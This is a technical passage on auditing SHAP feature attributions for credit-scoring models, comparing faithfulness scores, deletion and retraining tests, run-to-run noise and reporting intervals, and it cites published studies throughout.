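The strongest check uses a model so simple that the correct attributions can be calculated from its formula. The auditor trains a logistic regression on the same columns as the credit model, runs the same SHAP software on it with the same settings, and compares the results with the exact values. On the log-odds scale, a feature's exact interventional SHAP value is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value for that feature and the background average.

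Suppose the coefficient is 2.0 for the debt ratio and 0.5 for the number of late payments. An applicant has a debt ratio 0.1 above the background average and two more late payments than average. The correct SHAP values are 0.2 and 1.0. If the software's values differ by more than a small sampling error, the likely causes are a different output scale, different background data or too few sampled coalitions.

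The feature with the larger coefficient has the smaller contribution here, yet some benchmarks treat the coefficients as the correct attributions. *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness* (2022) found no significant correlation between SHAP values and logistic-regression coefficients on any dataset, while plain gradients matched the coefficients perfectly. *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark for attribution methods, also compares attributions with the coefficients. Plain gradients and Integrated Gradients got perfect scores on four of its measures. On its German credit data, the average rank correlation with the coefficients was 1.00 for plain gradients and −0.05 for SHAP, about the same as for random numbers. Multiplying each gradient by the feature's value, which turns a slope into a contribution, lowered the gradients' correlation to 0.06. So SHAP's low score comes mostly from the benchmark's use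 of coefficients as the correct attributions.

SHAP does much better when its attributions are compared with contributions. *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?* (2023) used models built as sums of known terms, some involving several features at once. SHAP had the smallest error of the methods tested, often by several orders of magnitude, but every method's error grew with the number of features and the strength of the interactions. Passing the logistic-regression check shows that the settings are right, but SHAP's error may still be large on a model with many interactions.

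To check attributions for the credit model itself, the auditor needs its exact Shapley values, which full enumeration can provide if there are few enough features. For a tree ensemble, the auditor can compare KernelSHAP with the background-data version of TreeSHAP on the same rows and background. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (2021) scores attributions by their correlation with exact Shapley values. Reporting the Euclidean distance too is useful because doubling every exact value still gives a correlation of 1.

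### Deletion tests

A deletion test replaces features in order of attributed importance and records how the model responds:

1. Compute the attribution for each test row and rank the features, largest first.
2. Record the model's output or accuracy on the original rows.
3. Replace the top feature in each row with a value that carries no information about that row, such as the column's median, and record the result.
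4. Do the same for the next feature, keeping the earlier replacements, until none are left.
5. Repeat the whole procedure with the features in random order.

If the attribution has identified the features that matter, the curve should fall faster than it does for a random order.

An example from Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, shows how interactions complicate this. A short credit history and high utilisation (using most of one's credit limit) together add 4 to an applicant's log-odds of default, but either one alone adds nothing. Past delinquency adds 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5, whatever the other features are. SHAP splits the 4 equally:

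| Factor | SHAP value | Fall in log-odds if only this factor is replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 |
| Inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Short history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |

The total is 9.5. Deleting the factors in three different orders leaves these log-odds above the reference:

| Factors replaced | SHAP order | Order of single-factor falls | Average over random orders |
|---|---|---|---|
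| 0 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| 1 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The SHAP values are exact, but for the first two steps their order does worse than a random one. Ordering factors by how far the prediction falls when each is replaced alone works well at first, but replacing the second factor in the interaction then changes nothing. A poor deletion curve for one applicant is therefore weak evidence against an attribution. A curve averaged over many rows is more informative, and if it is no better than the curve for a random order, the auditor should compare the attributions with exact values before trusting the ranking.

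The replacement value can affect the test result as much as the attribution does. *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022), from the US bank Capital One, was an early systematic study of this on tabular data. It compared three replacements when explaining neural networks on five datasets: the column's median, a random draw from the column, and the value farthest from the original. With the farthest value, performance on the study's synthetic data collapsed within the first 15% of features. It often fell below that of a model trained on shuffled outcomes, which suggested that the replacements had pushed the rows outside the range of the training data. By the study's measure of this problem, the farthest value was about three times as bad as the other two. Hameed and colleagues concluded that a steep fall in performance does not by itself confirm a good explanation.

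Categorical features need separate treatment. One-hot encoding splits each one into several yes-or-no columns, and in the German credit data 13 categorical features become 54 columns. Suppose an applicant's housing columns "owns", "rents" and "lives rent-free" have attributions of 0.06, 0.05 and 0.04, and income has 0.10. Income outranks each housing column, even though housing totals 0.15. If the test then changes only "owns" from 1 to 0, the row describes someone with no housing status. Hameed and colleagues add up the attributions of a feature's columns and replace the feature's value with another valid category, which made their deletion curves smoother.

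They also varied the reference rows used to compute the attributions. Attributions based on an applicant's five nearest neighbours did little better than a random order, while those based on rows of the opposite class did best. This doesn't make the nearest-neighbour attributions wrong, because they explain how the applicant differs from similar people, and a test that replaces values with column medians makes a different comparison. To check a particular attribution, the auditor should first draw replacements from the background data used to compute it, then repeat the test with another plausible replacement to see whether the result holds.

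### Correlating attributions with output changes

The auditor can also replace some features, record the change in output, and restore the row before trying others, rather than deleting features cumulatively. The score is the correlation between the changes in output and the attributions of the replaced features.

Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, used a score of this type on 32 classification datasets. They explained logistic regressions, random forests and XGBoost models with LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces each feature in turn and uses the change in output as that feature's attribution. They grouped the models by predictive performance and averaged the scores in each group. The best possible score is 1, and the group averages ranged from 0.79 to 0.99 for feature ablation,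 0.21 to 0.57 for KernelSHAP and −0.10 to 0.50 for LIME.

Pereira and colleagues attribute feature ablation's near-perfect scores to the similarity between the method and the test. The four-factor example shows the same effect. When the test replaces one factor at a time, the correlation is 1 for feature ablation by construction and −0.75 for the exact SHAP values. Sampling error probably also lowered the KernelSHAP scores, because the benchmark used 200 samples per explanation, while the datasets averaged 93 features and one had 1,776.

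In the same benchmark, the three methods had similar deletion scores, with averages that differed by at most about 0.04 within each group. Models with better predictive performance did not reliably have better faithfulness scores, so even an accurate model's explanations need to be checked.

The number of features replaced at once can change the correlation from strongly negative to strongly positive. In the four-factor example, the correlation for the same exactly computed SHAP values is −0.75 when factors are replaced one at a time, 0.45 in pairs and 0.95 in groups of three. Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *Developing Guidelines for Functionally-Grounded Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence using Tabular Data*, warn that fidelity results on tabular data often change with the settings of the test. A correlation therefore means very little unless it is reported with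 the group size and replacement values.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, proposed a score that uses the size of the error instead of a correlation. Let $I$ be a random change to the row $x$. The infidelity of an attribution $\phi$ is

$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\phi-[f(x)-f(x-I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

The term $I^{\top}\phi$ is the change in the model's output that the attribution predicts, and the term in square brackets is the actual change. A lower score is better. Here $\phi$ contains slopes, which the formula multiplies by the size of each feature's change. SHAP values are already contributions, so $I^{\top}\phi$ becomes the sum of the SHAP values of the replaced features. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing slopes and contributions separately.

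In the two-feature loan model, removing a feature means setting it back to the reference value of 0:

| Removed | Actual fall in output | Sum of SHAP values | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (late payment) | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.0225 |
| B (high debt) | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.0225 |
| A and B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |

If the three removals are equally likely, the infidelity is 0.015, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.12 in the predicted probability. The SHAP values are exact, so none of this error comes from the software.

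No attribution could bring the infidelity to zero. To match the single removals, it would have to give A 0.50 and B 0.40. It would then predict a fall of 0.90 when both are removed, but the actual fall is 0.60. The difference of 0.30 is the interaction, which is lost when either feature is removed, so adding the two values counts it twice. Infidelity is lowest, at 0.010, when A gets 0.40 and B gets 0.30, which spreads the discrepancy over the three removals as an error of 0.10 in each. LIME gave these same values for this model earlier, so it gets a better infidelity score than exact SHAP.

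The best attribution depends on how often the test makes each removal. If the test removes only one feature at a time, the best attribution is 0.50 and 0.40. Yeh and colleagues proved that Shapley values have the lowest possible infidelity when the removals follow the KernelSHAP weights, which force the attributions to sum to the change in the model's output when all the features are removed.

An attribution's infidelity is easier to interpret when reported alongside the lowest infidelity any attribution could achieve on the same test. Regressing the output changes on the same feature removals by least squares gives this minimum. A high minimum means that the model has strong interactions between features. For an additive model the minimum is zero, and exact SHAP values should reach it if the test replaces removed features with the same values used to compute SHAP.

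### Prediction gaps

OpenXAI also scores attributions without needing a correct answer. Its prediction gap on important features (PGI) adds a little random noise to the highest-ranked features and averages the absolute change in predicted probability:

$$\mathrm{PGI}=\mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\,|f(x)-f(x')|\,\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a noisy copy of the row $x$. A companion score, PGU, is computed with noise added to all the other features instead. A good ranking should have a high PGI and a low PGU.

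For neural networks on the benchmark's home-equity credit data, PGI was 0.059 for a random ranking, 0.061 for SHAP and 0.078 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the row. On census income data, the figures were 0.063, 0.070 and 0.100, in the same order.

The noise was small, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the default settings, so PGI measures the model's sensitivity close to the applicant's row. The one-feature example in the previous section showed that a SHAP value doesn't determine that sensitivity, so a low PGI isn't evidence against the SHAP value.

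The score is even less suitable for tree ensembles, because a little noise may not move any feature value across a split. Neither gap measures direction, so reversing every sign in an attribution doesn't change its score if the features are ranked by absolute value.

### Removal with retraining

Performance may fall in a deletion test because important information was removed or because the altered rows look unlike the training data. Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) in 2019 to separate these explanations. As Hameed and colleagues describe it, ROAR replaces the highest-ranked parts of each input with an average value, trains a new model on the altered data and measures that model's accuracy. Hooker and colleagues developed it for images, but the procedure works the same way for rows of a table.

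Retraining tests whether a new model needs a feature, whereas the other tests measure whether the fitted model uses it. In the previous section's example of duplicated columns, the model used only B, so interventional SHAP gave B all the credit and its exact copy, C, none. If the auditor replaces B with its average, the fitted model gives every applicant the same prediction. If the auditor then retrains, the new model uses C instead and is just as accurate as the original. A ROAR score would therefore suggest that B was unimportant, even though the fitted model relied on it entirely.

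The result is right about the data, since B carries no information that C lacks. Retraining helps a bank decide whether it needs to keep collecting a column, but it can't show whether an attribution describes the model that refused the applicant, because it replaces that model. Hameed and colleagues also point out that there is no agreed way to interpret detailed explanations in terms of retrained models.

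When the ranking differs from row to row, the positions of the replaced values depend on the attributions, which depend on the original model's predictions. A new model can learn from those positions, so its accuracy may stay high even after the test has removed the useful values. Replacing the same columns in every row avoids this, but then the test only evaluates a global ranking.

### Rebuilding the model's predictions

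If SHAP values describe how a model uses its features, it should be possible to predict the model's output from them. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, turned this idea into a test:

1. Compute SHAP values for the training rows.
2. For each feature, sort the rows by the feature's value, divide them into 20 groups of about equal size, and average the feature's SHAP values in each group. Joining these averages gives a curve, which is then shifted to average zero.
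3. For a row outside the training data, read each curve at the row's feature value and add the readings to the average prediction.
4. Compare the sums with the model's own predictions.

The score is $R^2$, which is 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the model's predictions. It is 1 for a perfect match, 0 for a result only as good as always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse.

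In the loan model example, we assume the four combinations of A and B are equally common and use all four as background data. The average prediction is then 0.325. The curve for A is 0.175 when A is 1 and −0.175 when A is 0, and the curve for B is 0.125 when B is 1 and −0.125 when B is 0. The last column below shows what happens if we swap the two values on each curve.

| A | B | Model | Rebuilt | Rebuilt from swapped curves |
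|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.025 | 0.625 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.375 | 0.275 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.275 | 0.375 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.625 | 0.025 |

The rebuilt predictions have an $R^2$ of 0.89, and the missing 0.11 is due to the interaction. Swapping the values lowers $R^2$ to −2.67, even though the curves contain the same numbers.

Selbæk and Hammer ran the test on 13 real datasets with random forests, gradient boosting, neural networks and support vector machines. SHAP's average $R^2$ was 0.798, and it fell to −0.416 when they randomly permuted the values along each curve. The drop shows that the score depends on the content of the attributions.

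The paper also compared SHAP with partial dependence, which sets a feature to the same value in every row and plots the average prediction for each value. Partial dependence scored 0.702, and SHAP did better on 12 of the 13 datasets. But on five synthetic datasets with independent features, SHAP was slightly worse every time, by 0.005 on average. The paper proves that partial dependence curves give the best possible additive summary of a model when the features are independent, so SHAP could not beat them there, and its advantage on the other datasets comes from dependence between features.

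Much of that advantage comes from scale. When Selbæk and Hammer let a regression stretch or shrink each curve, partial dependence rose to 0.805 and SHAP to 0.823. To check that the averaging step wasn't producing these high scores, they applied it to the model's raw predictions and got 0.781 after the same rescaling. That is only slightly lower than either method's score, so a fairly high score is possible after rescaling without any attributions.

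For an audit of individual decisions, the main weakness is that averaging can hide local errors. In the loan example, A's SHAP value is 0.2125 for applicants with high debt and 0.1375 for those without. If faulty software swapped these values, the average would still be 0.175 and the test would miss the mistake. The evidence is also limited for tables made up mostly of categories, because Selbæk and Hammer excluded datasets with more than 60% yes-or-no columns, including German credit.

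The shortcut of predicting a new row by averaging the total SHAP values of nearby rows does not test the individual values. It uses only each row's total, which equals that row's prediction minus the average prediction, so invented attributions would pass as long as they had the right totals.

### Testing the scores on damaged attributions

Selbæk and Hammer then tested the faithfulness scores themselves. They added noise to each explanation, at set multiples of each curve's own standard deviation, and recorded how often a score correctly ranked the original above the noisy version. Ranking at random would give a rate of 0.5.

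| Score | Noise of 0.5 | Noise of 2 | Permuted curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output changes | 0.940 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| Rebuilt predictions | 0.932 | 0.981 | 0.995 |
| Infidelity | 0.757 | 0.962 | 0.347 |
| Sparseness | 0.368 | 0.364 | 0.291 |
| Complexity | 0.341 | 0.338 | 0.283 |

Infidelity detected heavy noise but usually ranked the permuted version above the original. Permuting a curve keeps the sizes of the attributions but assigns them to the wrong feature values, and Selbæk and Hammer argue that infidelity mostly tests sizes. They made small random changes to the inputs, so this result may not hold when infidelity is measured by removing whole features, as in the loan example.

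Sparseness and complexity both measure how concentrated an attribution is on a few features. Noise tends to inflate the importance of some features at random, which makes the attribution more concentrated and improves both scores. Neither is meant to measure faithfulness, but they often appear next to faithfulness scores in benchmarks, so readers can easily mistake a better score for a better explanation.

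The correlation score did best here, although exact SHAP values got −0.75 on a version of it in the four-factor example. Selbæk and Hammer replaced random groups containing 30% of the features and compared good attributions with deliberately bad ones. A score can reliably tell these apart and still penalise exact SHAP values for interactions, so the two results are compatible. The experiment also damaged curves, which they acknowledge may favour a score based on curves.

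### Choosing a score for a purpose

Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness scores conflict because an attribution can be interpreted as more than one claim about the model. A reader can take it as a prediction of output changes, a ranking of features, or a list of features that were enough to produce the result. The auditor has to decide which claim the bank is making and choose a score that tests it.

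| Purpose | Suitable check |
|---|---|
| Confirm that the software computed the SHAP values correctly | Distance from exact values, on the credit model or a logistic regression |
| Support a ranking of features over many applicants | Deletion curve compared with random orders, using at least two replacement values |
| Predict the effect of replacing several features | Infidelity, reported with its lowest achievable value |
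| Find which features matter for small changes | Prediction gap, or direct queries to the model |
| Decide whether a column is worth collecting | Removal with retraining |
| Judge whether SHAP plots summarise the whole model | $R^2$ of rebuilt predictions |

Letters refusing credit are a harder case. US lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons, which must accurately describe the factors actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from Wells Fargo researchers that computes Shapley values relative to an approved applicant and lists the factors with the largest contributions. In the four-factor example, a letter with two reasons would list delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilisation would lower the log-odds by 4, more than correcting either of the listed factors. If the utilisation figure was a mistake, the applicant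 would have no reason from the letter to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of replacing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. Suppose the model adds 4 if an applicant has a short history, high utilisation or both. For an applicant with both, replacing either one changes nothing, so neither would appear in the letter, while SHAP would give each 2. Before approving the letter's reasons, an auditor should therefore replace the factors singly and in pairs, using reference values from applicants who only just qualified, and check for any large effect the letter omits.

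## Measuring how much repeated runs differ

Two runs of the same SHAP software on the same model and applicant can give different attributions, because the software may draw different background rows or coalitions each time. The size of this variation is called the noise floor. An auditor should measure it before any other stability test, such as making small changes to the applicant's data, because a change in attribution no larger than the noise floor could be due to the sampling alone.

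The earlier model $f = 0.10 + 0.40B + 0.30E$ shows how the variation arises. B and E are independent, and each is 1 for half of all applicants. For an applicant with $B = E = 1$, the interventional SHAP value of B is 0.40 times the share of background rows in which B is 0. With all applicants as the background, this value is 0.20. But a random sample of 100 rows might contain 44 or 57 such rows, which would make the value 0.176 or 0.228. The value of E averages 0.15 and varies in the same way.

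| Background rows | Standard deviation of B's value | Typical distance between two runs | Runs that rank E above B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.04 | 0.071 | about 15% |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.035 | about 2% |
| 400 | 0.01 | 0.018 | almost none |

Suppose the auditor uses 100 background rows and edits one field of the application, and the attribution moves by a Euclidean distance of 0.03. Rerunning the software without the edit would typically have moved it just as far.

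### Separating the explainer from the model

Retraining a model with a new random seed also changes its attributions, so the auditor needs two sets of runs:

1. Choose a sample of rows that includes the decisions under audit. Fix the model, the output scale and the SHAP settings.
2. Explain each row at least five times, with a new random seed and new background rows each time.
3. Compare every pair of runs. Five runs give ten pairs per row. For each pair, record the Euclidean distance, the top-3 overlap and whether the leading feature is the same.
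4. Retrain the model at least five times on the same data and settings with different training seeds. Check that the new models are about as accurate as the original.
5. Explain the same rows with each retrained model, keeping the background rows and the explanation seed fixed, and compare every pair again.

The auditor should report the two results separately because they have different causes. Variation between explanations of one model is estimation error, which more computation reduces. Variation between explanations of retrained models mostly reflects real differences in how the models use the features, and more computation on the explanations will not remove those differences.

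Only one model refused the applicant, so the explanation of that refusal isn't wrong just because the attributions change when the model is retrained. The changes matter if the bank makes a general claim about what drives default, or if it retrains the model every quarter and expects to keep giving similar reasons.

### How often the top features change

Hwang and colleagues used this two-seed design with decision trees, random forests, XGBoost and two kinds of neural network. They ran KernelSHAP five times per row with 100 background rows. Their study first appeared in January 2026. The figures here come from the October revision, which added a second credit dataset, Give Me Some Credit. The last column shows the FT-Transformer, a neural network designed for tables, which had the highest figure on each dataset when the background rows were a plain random sample.

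| Dataset | Rows | Features | Usually the larger source of variation | Run pairs with different top-3 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | Retraining | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | Retraining | 30% |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | Explainer | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | Explainer | 49% |

Small datasets leave more room for retrained models to differ, which fits this pattern, but four datasets are too few to establish a rule.

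KernelSHAP evaluated every coalition on the three datasets with ten features or fewer, so the variation between explanations of the same model must have come from the background rows. The background-data version of TreeSHAP would vary in the same way.

On Give Me Some Credit, even the top-ranked feature differed between two runs on the same FT-Transformer and applicant 43% of the time. The lists can be even less stable when there are many features. Hwang and colleagues also explained neural networks trained on a heart-rhythm dataset with 278 features, using 1,024 coalitions and keeping only ten features in each explanation. Between 78% and 84% of run pairs had different top-3 features.

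Explanations generally varied more for predicted probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6 than for those below 0.1 or above 0.9. But on Give Me Some Credit, the rankings were sometimes less stable for confident predictions. Only 6.7% of the borrowers in that dataset ran into serious payment trouble, so a confident prediction of low risk is usually close to the reference prediction. The attributions add up to the difference between the two, and when that difference is small, small errors are enough to reorder them.

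### Reference levels and chance agreement

Euclidean distance showed almost none of these changes. On every dataset, the share of run pairs whose distance exceeded Hwang and colleagues' reference level rounded to 0%. The meaning of this result depends on how they set that level.

They imagined dividing a fixed total attribution $T$ among $d$ features at random, twice, and calculated how far apart the two results would typically be:

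$$T\sqrt{\frac{2}{\kappa+1}\Big(1-\sum_{i=1}^{d} m_i^2\Big)}$$

Here $m_i$ is feature $i$'s average share of the total, and a higher $\kappa$ keeps the random divisions closer to these averages. They set $T$ to 0.4 and tried values of $\kappa$ from 5 to 15. A leading group of one third of the features, rounded down, received between 60% and 80% of the total on average. Features within each group had equal average shares. With eight features, the formula gives between 0.116 and 0.206, depending on these settings, and they used the lowest result as the reference level. Therefore, 0.08 of the total 0.40 could move from one feature to another between two runs, and the difference would still be below the reference level.

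For rankings, they started with one order of the features and made two slightly scrambled copies of it. Each pair of features whose order was reversed multiplied a scrambled ranking's probability by a fixed factor, for which they tried 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. They measured the difference between two top-3 lists as 1 minus the fraction of features in either list that appear in both. If the lists differ by one feature, this is $1 - 2/4 = 0.5$. The reference level for German Credit was 0.298, so replacing even one feature in the list exceeded it.

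The level for distance is therefore much harder to exceed than the level for top-3 lists, which exaggerates the contrast between 0% and 28%. The researchers also chose the central parameter values to match the variation they typically observed, so neither level is an independent standard. The finding doesn't depend on these levels, because the lists changed while the distances stayed small. An auditor can simply report the share of run pairs whose top-3 lists differ.

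The overlap expected by chance is an easier reference to calculate. If two top-3 lists are random selections from eight features, each feature in one list has a 3/8 chance of being in the other. The lists therefore share 1.125 features on average, an overlap of 37.5%. They share at least two features 29% of the time, so an overlap of two out of three is weak evidence that two rankings are related. With 30 features, the average overlap is 10%, and random lists share at least two features only 2% of the time. For repeated runs on the same model and row, however, an overlap above chance is very weak evidence of stability, because exact SHAP values would agree completely.

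### Differences between equally accurate models

SHAP values vary most between retrained models when features carry the same information. Suppose a bank trains a tree model on the duplicated columns B and C from the earlier example. Because the columns are identical, the model may split on either one, depending on the training seed. One model gives B an interventional SHAP value of 0.20 and C zero, and the next reverses the two values. Both models make the same prediction for every real applicant, and each attribution is correct for its model.

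Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turned this into a theorem about global rankings. If training can produce one model that relies more on B and another that relies more on C, a ranking faithful to each model must put B first for one and C first for the other. A ranking that stays the same across both models must either be wrong about one of them or leave the two features tied. In a survey of 77 public datasets, they found that rankings were unstable under retraining in 68%.

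The size of the effect depends on the type of model. In Caraker and colleagues' idealised account of gradient boosting, the feature that the first tree happens to split on gets $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times the importance of an equally useful feature, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two. When $\rho$ is 0.9, the ratio is 5.3. In random forests, the gap shrinks as the number of trees grows.

The retrained models are all about equally accurate, so accuracy can't show which one has the "right" attribution. Sepúlveda, Baesens and Verdonck likewise conclude in *A Benchmark Study on the Stability of Interpretability in Credit Scoring*, from synthetic and real credit data, that predictive performance alone doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

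Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging importance scores across at least 25 retrained models. They report that this brings the rate of reversed rankings below 1%. The average is useful for describing what such models tend to rely on, but if the bank uses only one of them, the average can give C half the credit for a decision that C played no part in.

### More background rows

The standard deviation due to background sampling falls with the square root of the number of background rows, so halving it takes four times as many rows and four times as many predictions. With eight features, five runs that evaluate every coalition take 128,000 predictions at 100 background rows and 512,000 at 400.

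Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, tested how background size affects the variance of SHAP values for a neural network that predicted deaths in intensive care. They drew 100 random backgrounds at each of several sizes and explained 13,476 admissions with each background. Increasing the background from 100 to 1,000 rows should cut the variance about tenfold. It fell by a factor of 14 for age, 11 for systolic blood pressure and 5 for heart rate.

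The global rankings improved less. Yuan and colleagues divided each ranking into quarters and compared the features in each quarter across runs, scoring identical sets as 1. The average score rose from 0.87 to 0.92. A stricter score, which also required neighbouring features to be in the same order, rose from 0.43 to 0.64. The middle of the ranking was less stable than the top and bottom. This is partly due to the scoring, because features can cross two edges of a middle quarter but only one edge of the top or bottom quarter.

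The SHAP package's documentation suggests 100 background rows. Hwang and colleagues' results show that this can be too few when the top reasons matter. They also tried up to 1,600 rows, and disagreement over the top three features did not fall with every increase, so the auditor should measure the noise floor again after enlarging the background.

Some analysts instead summarise the background with K-means clustering, which replaces thousands of rows with a few typical ones. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, this made runs agree closely with each other, but their results often differed from those computed with the full training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, the top-3 list differed from the full-data list 89% of the time with K-means, compared with 6% for a random sample of the same size. The summary rows define a different background, and the software accurately computed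 the attributions for that background.

### Fixed seeds

With a fixed seed, the sampling error is the same in every run. If the seed draws 100 background rows and 60 of them have $B = 0$, the software gives B a value of 0.24 every time, although the value for all applicants is 0.20. A bank could also try several seeds and keep the one that produces the most convenient reasons. Five runs with five recorded seeds are just as reproducible, and they also show how much the values vary.

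Setting the seed may not make the result fully repeatable. Hwang and colleagues note that the seed setting they used did not control all of KernelSHAP's internal randomness when it sampled coalitions. An auditor who needs to reproduce an attribution should save the actual background rows and run the software twice to check that the results match.

### Better coalition sampling

With the SHAP package's default settings, coalition sampling adds its own noise when there are twelve or more features. Sampling more coalitions or choosing them better reduces this noise.

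Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, proposed Leverage SHAP. It chooses a coalition size, with every size equally likely, and then picks a coalition of that size at random, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. It adjusts the regression weights so that the fit still estimates the Shapley values. Musco and Witter proved that the number of predictions needed for a given accuracy grows only slightly faster than the number of features.

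Leverage SHAP had about half the squared error of the SHAP package's KernelSHAP on average across eight datasets, measured against exact TreeSHAP values. On census income data, with ten coalitions per feature, the median error was about 3% of the length of the attribution vector for Leverage SHAP, 7% for the package's KernelSHAP, and 20% for a basic KernelSHAP without paired sampling or other refinements. Leverage SHAP treats the value function as given, so it doesn't reduce noise from the background rows.

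*Shaping Up SHAP*, presented by Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues at the AAAI conference in 2024, groups coalitions into layers. Layer 1 contains those with exactly one feature known or exactly one unknown, layer 2 those with two known or two unknown, and so on. With 15 features and a budget of 1,200, KernelSHAP evaluates all 240 coalitions in the first two layers and samples the other 960 at random from the remaining five. The paper's version also evaluates all 910 coalitions in layer 3, so it draws only the last 50 at random. With a budget of exactly 1,150, it completes the first three layers with no random draws, and every run gives the same result.

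Using layer 1 alone takes very little computation, since it needs only two coalitions per feature, but the results can be consistently wrong. Suppose a model adds 6 to the log-odds only when three warning flags are all present, and a fourth flag always adds 1. The exact SHAP values are 2, 2, 2 and 1. Layer 1 averages each flag's effect when it is added first and when it is added last, which gives 3, 3, 3 and 1, and then subtracts 0.75 from each so that they sum to 7. The result is 2.25, 2.25, 2.25 and 0.25 in every run. The fourth flag loses three-quarters of its value even though it isn't part of the interaction.

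In Kelodjou and colleagues' own tests, layer-1 scores were very close to the exact SHAP values on housing data, but for a random forest on credit-card defaults, the average $R^2$ between them was 0.02 across ten customers. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, point out that a method would get a perfect stability score if it always returned the same arbitrary numbers.

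### Intervals and ties

Some variation usually remains, and the auditor can report it as an interval. To support a claim that one feature matters more than another, the auditor should calculate the gap between their values in each run and report an interval for the average gap, because errors in the two values may be related. Suppose five runs give gaps between features B and E of 0.06, 0.02, 0.07, 0.05 and 0.03. The average is 0.046 and the standard deviation is 0.021. Dividing the standard deviation by $\sqrt{5}$ gives a standard error of 0.009. For five runs, the 95% interval is the average plus or minus 2.78 standard errors, or 0.020 to 0.072. The interval excludes zero, so the auditor can rank B above E.

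If KernelSHAP evaluates every coalition, averaging five runs with 200 background rows each gives the same result as one run with all 1,000 rows. Both take about the same amount of computation, but only the separate runs provide an interval. The interval covers only sampling error, so it can be narrow even when a poorly chosen background makes the value wrong.

Caraker and colleagues use a similar test for retrained models. They divide the average gap between two features by its standard error and treat the features as tied if the absolute value of the result is below 1.96. They suggest using at least five models, but 1.96 is too lenient for so few, and the 2.78 used above is safer. They also give the number of models needed to settle a ranking as $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$, where $\Delta$ is the true gap and $\sigma$ is the gap's standard deviation across models. If the variation is roughly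 normal, averaging that many models leaves about a 5% chance of getting the order wrong. With a standard deviation of 0.05, a gap of 0.02 needs 17 models, while a gap of 0.005 needs 271, in which case it makes more sense to report a tie.

An interval for the average doesn't show whether the next single run would rank the features in the same order. Conti and colleagues run the explainer 50 times per row and measure how much the features' attribution values overlap. They then count how far down the ranking the features all stay clearly separated from one another. If the values are normally distributed with equal spread, two features count as separated when their means are at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart. SHAP values were almost identical from run to run on two of their four datasets. On the other two, some features overlapped, mostly the less important ones. Five runs were usually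 enough to estimate the overlap, but on one dataset they gave too low an estimate.

Averages over a whole dataset can hide individual applicants whose reasons are unreliable. For the median German Credit applicant, Hwang and colleagues found three features that were in the top three in at least four of the five runs. One applicant, whom the FT-Transformer gave a 94% probability of being a bad risk, had no such feature:

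| Feature | Median SHAP value | Range over five runs | Range of ranks | Runs in top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savings | 0.055 | 0.028 to 0.065 | 1–4 | 3 |
| Checking account | 0.050 | 0.025 to 0.065 | 1–5 | 3 |
| Credit amount | 0.042 | 0.018 to 0.088 | 1–6 | 3 |
| Credit history | 0.038 | 0.005 to 0.047 | 3–11 | 3 |
| Duration | 0.020 | 0.015 to 0.070 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Existing credits | 0.004 | 0.004 to 0.084 | 2–11 | 1 |

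Each of these runs would have given this applicant three reasons in the letter, and no two runs would have given the same three. The auditor should rerun SHAP on such a case with many more background rows and coalitions. If the order still changes, the bank can report the leading features as a tied group, but it has no basis for naming one of them as the main reason.

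## Measuring how attributions respond to small input changes

Once the auditor knows the noise floor, they can change an applicant's data slightly and measure how much the attribution changes. If a clerk enters an income of $41,900 instead of $42,000, the applicant would expect the same reasons for a refusal. If the attribution changes by more than the noise floor, either the explanation method is unreliable or the model treats the two rows differently, and the auditor has to find out which.

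### Three measures of sensitivity

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, argued that similar inputs should have similar explanations. Their measure comes from Lipschitz continuity. A function is Lipschitz continuous if its outputs never differ by more than some constant times the distance between the inputs. They estimate the smallest such constant near a row $x$:

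$$\hat L(x)=\max_{\|x'-x\|\le \epsilon}\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2}{\|x-x'\|_2}$$

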